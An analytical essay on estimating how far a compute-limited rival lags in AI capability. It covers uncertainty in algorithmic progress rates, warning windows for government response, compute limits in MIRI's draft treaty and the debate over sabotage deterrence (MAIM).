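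Epoch AI had to deal with the "never" cases in a 2023 model that forecast when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model drew growth rates for algorithms, spending and hardware at random, many times over, and counted how often the available compute passed an estimated requirement. The median date was 2029, the 10th percentile was 2025 and the 90th was 2084, so the range was lopsided in the same way as the lag. In 9% of runs the change didn't come by 2100, so the model had no average date to report. Epoch AI at first rescaled the results to cover only runs in which it came this century, and stopped doing so in January 2024. (It also warned that a simple extrapolation like this can exaggerate the chance of very late dates.)

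Percentiles also show how likely the lag is to exceed a given length. Parrack describes America's nine-to-one advantage as a "multiyear" lead on compute, which may well be true of the compute itself. Against a rival with fixed hardware, that advantage is a capability lead of two years or more only if *a* is 3 or less. Under the distribution fitted to Ho's interval, the chance of that is about one in six.

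### Errors in the compute ratio matter less

The estimated ratio for the top five developers in each country is 10, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. The top of that interval is three times the bottom, but the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so it is only 1.6 times as long at 18 as at 6. At *a* = 10, the lag is 9 months for a ratio of 6 and 15 months for a ratio of 18. Lowering *a* from 50 to 2 has a larger effect, multiplying the lag by 5.6.

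The compute ratio would cause as much uncertainty in the lag as *a* does only if an analyst were unsure whether the leader had 4 times the follower's compute or 2,100 times. Recent estimates for the two countries are much closer together. Parrack's ratio of 9 gives a lag 13% longer than the ratio of 7 that Dan Wang uses in Freedom Frequency.

The interval of 6 to 18 covers errors in counting but not the choice of what to count. Ratios between individual American and Chinese training runs in 2025 ranged from 4.4 to 119, depending on the models compared, and the highest ratio gives a lag 3.2 times as long as the lowest. An analyst who has chosen the right ratio for the question should spend most of the remaining effort on estimating *a*.

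### Combining the two ranges

Pairing the extremes of the two 80% intervals gives a range for the lag that covers more than 80% of the probability. The lowest ratio with the fastest progress (6 and 50) gives 5.5 months, and the highest ratio with the slowest progress (18 and 2) gives 50 months. There is a 10% chance that the ratio is above 18 and a 10% chance that *a* is below 2, but if the two errors are independent, the chance of both is only 1%.

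A simulation combines the ranges properly. Each run has three steps:

1. Draw ln *R* from a normal distribution with mean 2.34 and standard deviation 0.43, which puts 80% of ratios between 6 and 18.
2. Draw ln *a* from a normal distribution with mean 2.30 and standard deviation 1.26, which puts 80% of yearly factors between 2 and 50.
3. Divide the first number by the second and multiply by 12 to get the lag in months. If ln *a* is zero or less, record "never".

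After many runs, the median lag settles at 12 months, and 80% of the lags fall between 6.7 and 41.0 months. About 3% of the runs end in "never". The range from pairing the extremes, 5.5 to 50 months, covers about 88% of the runs. Holding the ratio at its median narrows the 80% range only slightly, to 7.2–40.5 months, so nearly all the spread comes from *a*.

Discarding the "never" runs, which are only the slowest 3%, lowers the top of the range from 41 months to 32, because every percentile then moves towards the faster runs. An analyst might reasonably believe that methods never get worse, but should then choose a distribution for *a* that stays above 1 and still has the right interval, instead of discarding runs.

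One option is to make ln *a* itself lognormal, so that it can't reach zero. With the same 80% interval for *a* and a ratio of 10, the lag still has an 80% range of 7 to 40 months, and its average exists (21 months). But the interval alone doesn't determine the median, and the median *a* is now 5.2 instead of 10, which raises the median lag from 12 months to 17. The simpler normal distribution for ln *a* fits Ho's estimate better because it puts the median *a* at exactly his best guess of 10, although it also produces those few impossible-looking runs.

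### A follower that keeps adding chips is easier to predict

Hardware growth shortens the lag, and it shortens long lags the most. The table gives the lag in months for a tenfold compute ratio at different growth rates for the follower's compute. The 2.9 rate is the past growth rate of the largest Chinese language models.

| Yearly hardware growth | *a* = 2 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 50 | Longest lag divided by shortest |
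|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 2-fold | 20 | 9 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 2.9-fold | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 5-fold | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2.4 |

When hardware grows, the formula divides by ln *a* + ln *g*, and ln *g* keeps the sum well above zero even when progress in methods is slow. At fivefold growth the lag can't exceed 17 months unless methods get worse, so the lag has an average again, about 7.6 months, close to the median of 7. The range of central lags across the five published estimates also narrows, from 9 to 27 months with fixed hardware to 6 to 10 months with fivefold growth.

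At *a* = 10, freezing a rival's hardware therefore lengthens the lag from 7 months to 12 and widens the range from 5–12 months to 7–40. In the simulation, the chance of a lag longer than two years rises from under 2% to 19%. A government that imposed a complete blockade would have a longer lead on average but would be much less certain of its length.

Most of this extra uncertainty disappears if the blockade lets some compute through. For a rival whose compute only doubles each year, the longest lag in the table is 20 months, half the longest lag for a rival whose compute doesn't grow.

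Once hardware is growing, uncertainty in the compute ratio matters more relative to uncertainty in *a*. Varying *R* from 6 to 18 still changes the lag by a factor of 1.6, but varying *a* from 2 to 50 now changes it by a factor of only 2.4. The follower's hardware growth rate is a third source of error. At *a* = 10, cutting that rate from fivefold to 1.6-fold lengthens the lag from 7 months to 10.

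### Errors that more data would reduce

Some of the spread in *a* comes from having too few models with known training compute. If companies published the compute behind every release, these intervals would shrink. Researchers could also answer some open questions, such as whether the compute savings depend on the size of the training run. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't test this because their starting models didn't cover a wide enough range of sizes.

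Data on a thousand more models wouldn't separate the effects of better methods from those of larger compute budgets if the two still arrived together. Separating them would take an expensive experiment, such as retraining GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the methods of its day (an example from the Epoch AI essay).

Published rates also differ in what they describe. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources give nearly the same halving time: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 from Amodei and 7.5 from *The Price of Progress*. The first describes the compute needed for pre-training, the second is an executive's guess about his industry, and the third describes the cost of running finished models. With fixed hardware, these halving times would put the lag for a tenfold compute ratio between 20 and 27 months. But because the three figures don't estimate the same quantity,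 their agreement is not evidence that the lag is known to within seven months.

Uncertainty about which rate applies needs different treatment from sampling error. Suppose it is unclear whether a follower can get the leader's improved training data or only its core learning methods. Ho's factor of 10 would fit the first case and Byrnes's 1.3 the second, so the lag would be either one year or nearly nine. If an analyst gives each case half the probability and reports a median between them, the result is a lag that neither case predicts. Reporting a separate range for each case, along with what evidence would decide between them, is more informative. Here that would be evidence about the follower's access to data, which further work on *a* would not provide.

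Even a perfect measurement of past progress would leave the future rate uncertain, because a forward lag depends on what researchers discover during the wait, including any sudden gains or acceleration.

### When the errors are linked

The simulation drew the ratio and the yearly factor independently. If errors in the two are correlated, drawing them independently is wrong, and the true range can be narrower or wider than the simulated one.

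Whitfill and colleagues' estimate shows how it can be narrower. They divided the growth in the length of task that AI models can complete by its responsiveness to compute, both measured in logarithms, to get the growth of effective compute. They then subtracted the growth of training compute to get ln *a*. They calculated the interval by repeating this 10,000 times with resampled data and a randomly drawn responsiveness.

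From 2019 to 2025 the task length doubled about every seven months. With the main estimate of 0.454 for the responsiveness of task length to effective compute, that means effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. Algorithmic progress, *a*, was therefore 3.4-fold a year if hardware growth, *g*, was fourfold, or 2.7-fold if *g* was fivefold. Either way, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same hardware growth trails by 10.6 months, because the product of *a* and *g* is the same. A simulation that drew *a* and *g* separately would sometimes pair 3.4 with fivefold growth, or 2.7 with fourfold, and would produce a false spread of 9.7 to 11.5 months.

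The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found would link the two rates in the other direction. If growing compute budgets produced most of the measured progress, slow hardware growth would tend to accompany slow algorithmic progress. Suppose *g* is either 2 or 5 and *a* is either 3 or 10. With independent inputs, half the probability falls on the mixed cases, which give lags of 9 and 10 months. If the inputs are always both low or both high, the lag is either 15 months or 7. With scale-dependent gains, freezing a rival's hardware would also reduce its gains from better methods, so the lag would be longer than in the simulation.

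The link is closest when an analyst infers *a* from a measured lag and then uses it to predict the same lag. Epoch AI's seven-month average for China, with a ratio of 10 and fivefold growth, implies an *a* of about 10. Putting these values back into the formula returns seven months, even if the ratio is wrong. If the ratio were really 18, the implied *a* would be 28, and the lag would still be seven months. A simulation that kept *a* at 10 and drew a ratio of 18 would wrongly give nine months. The simulation should instead draw the lag, the ratio and the growth rate, and calculate *a* from them in each run.

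A measured lag can still be used to predict the lag at a different ratio. If growth rates and access to methods stay the same, the new lag is the old one multiplied by ln *R* (new) / ln *R* (old), so the calculation doesn't require *a*. Wang gives a ratio of about 7 and a lead of six to nine months. If the ratio doubled to 14, the lead would grow to 8 to 12 months.

The effect of freezing the follower's hardware is harder to predict from the same figures, because *a* no longer drops out. With a six-month lag, the follower progresses fast enough to close a sevenfold gap twice a year, and with a nine-month lag, 1.33 times a year. Hardware that grows fivefold a year accounts for 0.83 of either rate. Without that growth, the follower would close the gap 1.17 or 0.51 times a year, which gives a lag of 10 or 24 months. The three months of uncertainty in Wang's estimate would grow to more than a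 year.

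## What the uncertainty does to warning time

A government that sees a rival approaching a dangerous capability can't use the whole lag. It has to notice the approach, decide what to do and do it, all before the rival arrives. The time left over is its *warning window*:

warning window = lag − time to notice, decide and act.

The lag here is the forward lag, counted from the day the leader reaches the capability. Suppose the government takes three months to notice, two to decide and four to act, or nine in all. For a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips, the lag was 40 months at the slow end of Ho's range, 12 at his best guess and 7 at the fast end. Subtracting nine months leaves windows of 31, 3 and −2 months. A negative window means the rival reaches the capability before the response is complete.

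Subtracting the response time from the lag magnifies any percentage error in the lag. If the lag is 12 months and the response time is 9, the window is 3 months, and a 10% error in the lag is 1.2 months, or 40% of the window. The percentage error is multiplied by the lag divided by the window, a ratio that is four here and grows without limit as the response time approaches the lag.

With the distribution fitted to Ho's interval, there is a 27% chance that a nine-month response leaves no window. Cutting the response to six months lowers that chance to 3%, and lengthening it to a year raises it to 50%. A faster response would give the government more time, while a better estimate of *a* could only help it find out whether it has enough.

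A rival that keeps adding chips leaves even less time. At fivefold hardware growth, the three lags are 12, 7 and 5 months, and the windows are 3, −2 and −4 months. The measured lag between American and Chinese models, about seven months, is also shorter than the nine months needed to respond. When the lag is this short, the response has to begin before the leader has the capability, so the government also needs to forecast the leader's progress. That is hard, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

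### How long a limit on training size lasts

Governments could also try to keep everyone from reaching a capability by limiting the compute used in each training run. Under a fixed limit, developers are in the same position as a follower whose compute never grows. If the capability takes 100 times the permitted compute today, they can reach it within the limit after ln 100 / ln *a* years. That is 6.6 years at *a* = 2, 4.2 at 3, 2 at 10 and 1.2 at 50. To keep the hundredfold margin, governments would have to divide the limit by *a* every year.

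Inspectors who count chips face the same problem. In the example from Scher and Thiergart, the cluster needed for a fixed capability shrinks tenfold in about two years, so inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters over time or monitor small ones from the start. A cheater with a fixed budget gains even faster, because computing per dollar also improves about 1.3-fold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, they close a hundredfold gap in 4.2 years on their own and in 3.4 years when combined with cheaper computing.

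Scher and Thiergart also warn that a state could cheat by splitting a large training run between sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one with 100,000. A state could easily afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts.

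### A treaty designed around a threefold rate

The most detailed proposal for a limit on training compute comes from MIRI's governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. The aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) until somebody knows how to build it safely.

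The ceiling is set below the training compute of some models that anyone can already download, partly to allow for better methods. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the ceiling. If the compute needed to train an equally good model falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could match R1 within the ceiling after 15 months. If it falls tenfold each year (*a* = 10), that would take seven months.

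The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so the times in the previous section apply to them too. At *a* = 3, a run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would fit under the monitoring threshold in 4.2 years, and nobody would have to report it.

Small clusters are another weak point. The treaty would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes secret training on that scale impractical. After one more year of algorithmic progress, the same 16 chips could match the result in eight months if *a* is 3, or in about ten weeks if *a* is 10. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

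The proposed treaty would therefore restrict research as well as training, though its proponents admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want the treaty to last for decades if necessary. A halt that long would need limits on research because, under the lag formula, a hundredfold margin lasts 20 years only if efficiency improves by no more than 26% a year. The limits would cover better training methods and more efficient chips, with exemptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

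The paper describes sudden gains as more worrying than the average rate. At a steady threefold a year, it says, there would probably be plenty of signs that the treaty was becoming unstable. But the paper cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at once. A gain of that size would shorten the life of a hundredfold margin from 4.2 years to 2.4, possibly with no warning. To allow for this, the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

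A month after the proposal came out, MIRI published Scher's much faster estimate of the catch-up rate. At 20-fold a year, a hundredfold margin lasts 18 months, and his interval gives a range of 10 months to 6.6 years. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so someone breaking the limit to build one would have no model to copy. The faster rate is therefore a better guide to how long the limit would keep today's best models out of reach than to how long it would delay superintelligence.

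### Forethought's reply

Forethought thinks the threefold rate overstates how quickly a compute limit would weaken. If the largest gains came from methods that save more compute on bigger runs, part of the measured progress depended on growing compute budgets and would not continue under a hard cap. The case for banning research would then be weaker.

A hundredfold compute margin lasts 3.9 years at Forethought's 7-month doubling time, which is measured along the actual growth of compute, and 7.2 years at its 13-month doubling time for runs of a fixed size. Without the one-off switch to Transformers, the fixed-size figure would be more than 33 years.

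That last figure is too optimistic to base a treaty on, because it leaves out better data and post-training. It also provides little evidence about the sudden gains and new kinds of AI that concern Scher and colleagues. Forethought itself says its argument could raise estimates of future progress as well as lower them.

The same argument counts against plans that restrict research while letting training runs grow. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal to raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing the improvement of methods. If a method's advantage grows with compute, researchers become more likely to find it by chance as runs get larger. For example, at today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat the design it replaced.

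### Surprise or false alarm

A state watching a rival can assume slow progress and be surprised, or assume fast progress and act on a false alarm. Suppose the rival will arrive in either 40 months (*a* = 2) or 12 months (*a* = 10), and the state needs nine months to respond. If it assumes the slow rate, it can spend a year or two gathering evidence, but under the fast rate it has to start responding almost at once. The table gives the harm from each outcome in arbitrary units, with surprise five times as bad as a false alarm.

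| | Progress is slow | Progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Assume slow and wait | 0 | 10 (surprise) |
| Assume fast and act | 2 (false alarm) | 0 |

If the two rates are equally likely, waiting has an expected loss of 5 and acting has an expected loss of 1. Acting is better whenever the chance of fast progress is above one in six. If the two losses were swapped, the state should wait unless that chance is above five in six.

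The choice is usually less stark, because a state can plan for any date in between. Suppose every month by which the rival beats the planned date costs *k* times as much as every month by which the state prepares too early. The best date to plan for is then the one that the rival has a 1/(1 + *k*) chance of beating. For a tenfold compute ratio, fixed hardware and the distribution fitted to Ho's interval, this gives:

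| Cost of surprise relative to false alarm (*k*) | Chance that the rival comes sooner | Yearly factor to assume | Lag to plan for (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 4.3 | 19 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 23 | 9 |
| 10 | 9% | 53 | 7 |

All four rows use the same evidence about *a*. A government could sensibly use several of them at once, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. It makes sense to request inspections as if progress were fast, since an unnecessary inspection does little harm. But a government considering a missile strike should want strong evidence that the rival is close, because an unnecessary strike could start a war.

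### Warning time in the debate over sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, a rival state will sabotage the project. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. It has to come before the project succeeds, so deterrence depends on warning.

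If the watching state is the one that is behind, the lag formula can't give its warning time, which runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the rival's success. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest counting from when a large fleet of AI systems begins designing its successors without human help. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that, which they consider plenty of time to intervene. If a response takes nine months, a two-year run-up leaves 15 months to spare, but a six-month run-up is too short. A state could respond much faster if it had spies and cyberweapons in place beforehand, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing these is already part of the security services' job.

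David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, thinks this starting point is too late. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that the final stage could happen too quickly to detect and respond to. A rival could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe.

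Drawing the line earlier gives more warning but also more false alarms, because chips have many uses. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and prepare sabotage, but China is only building a national cloud-computing service. Officials watching chips can also make the opposite mistake and miss a better method. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials and needed far less hardware than its American rivals.

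He also describes how fear of surprise could reinforce itself. If each side expects the other to attack once it looks close to success, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce it. This fairly defends having some system of deterrence, but it doesn't lengthen the window.

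Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviews both sides and considers the case of China watching America. China won't notice in time if progress is too fast, and America may never get far enough ahead to be a threat if it is too slow. If progress falls in between, taking months to years, China would probably have time to respond unless a breakthrough surprised it. Delaney puts the chance that threats or sabotage will delay American development by at least six months at about 25%, which is the product of three probabilities (70%, 60% and 60%) based on personal judgment.

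### What would change the estimate, and when

A government can revise its estimate as evidence comes in. The table starts from a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, no new chips and *a* = 10. In that case, a response that takes nine months leaves a window of three months. Each row changes one assumption.

| What the government learns | Lag (months) | Window (months) | When it is likely to find out |
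|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed falls 20-fold a year | 9 | 0 | After a year or more of model releases |
| Rival's compute doubles every year | 9 | 0 | During construction of large sites, much later for rented or smuggled chips |
| Rival loses half its chips | 16 | 7 | At once, if the government cut them off |
| New methods reach the rival six months late | 18 | 9 | After the rival's next release or two |
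| Copying is worth a threefold gain in compute | 6 | −3 | When the leader traces the accounts, or at the rival's next release |

Changes in hardware often show up first. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Satellites can spot a building site but, according to Scher and Thiergart, probably can't show whether the finished data centre will run AI. Rented chips are harder to track because a rival can add them almost immediately and without building anything.

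The rate of progress takes longer to measure. The best public evidence is a new model that matches an old one with less training compute. After six months, such a model should need 58% of the original compute if *a* is 3 and 32% if *a* is 10. Outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to hide the difference. After a year the figures are 33% and 10%, which are easier to tell apart. But if *a* is 10, the rival in the table arrives after that same year, so a government that waits for clear evidence has used up the whole lag.

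The draft treaty would provide better data. Developers would have to submit their code, training data and planned compute before any run above 10²² FLOP, and hand over copies of the model on request. Inspectors could then compare compute with capability as soon as a run finished, without waiting for a public release or guessing how much compute the run used. Scher and colleagues want the treaty's technical body to use these runs to follow progress and adjust the limits.

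Declared runs could use only approved methods, however, so they wouldn't reveal a hidden discovery. For that, Scher and colleagues rely on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, few enough for governments to track where most of them work. A whistleblower might report a new method before anyone had trained a large model with it, months before a repeat run using less compute could reveal it.
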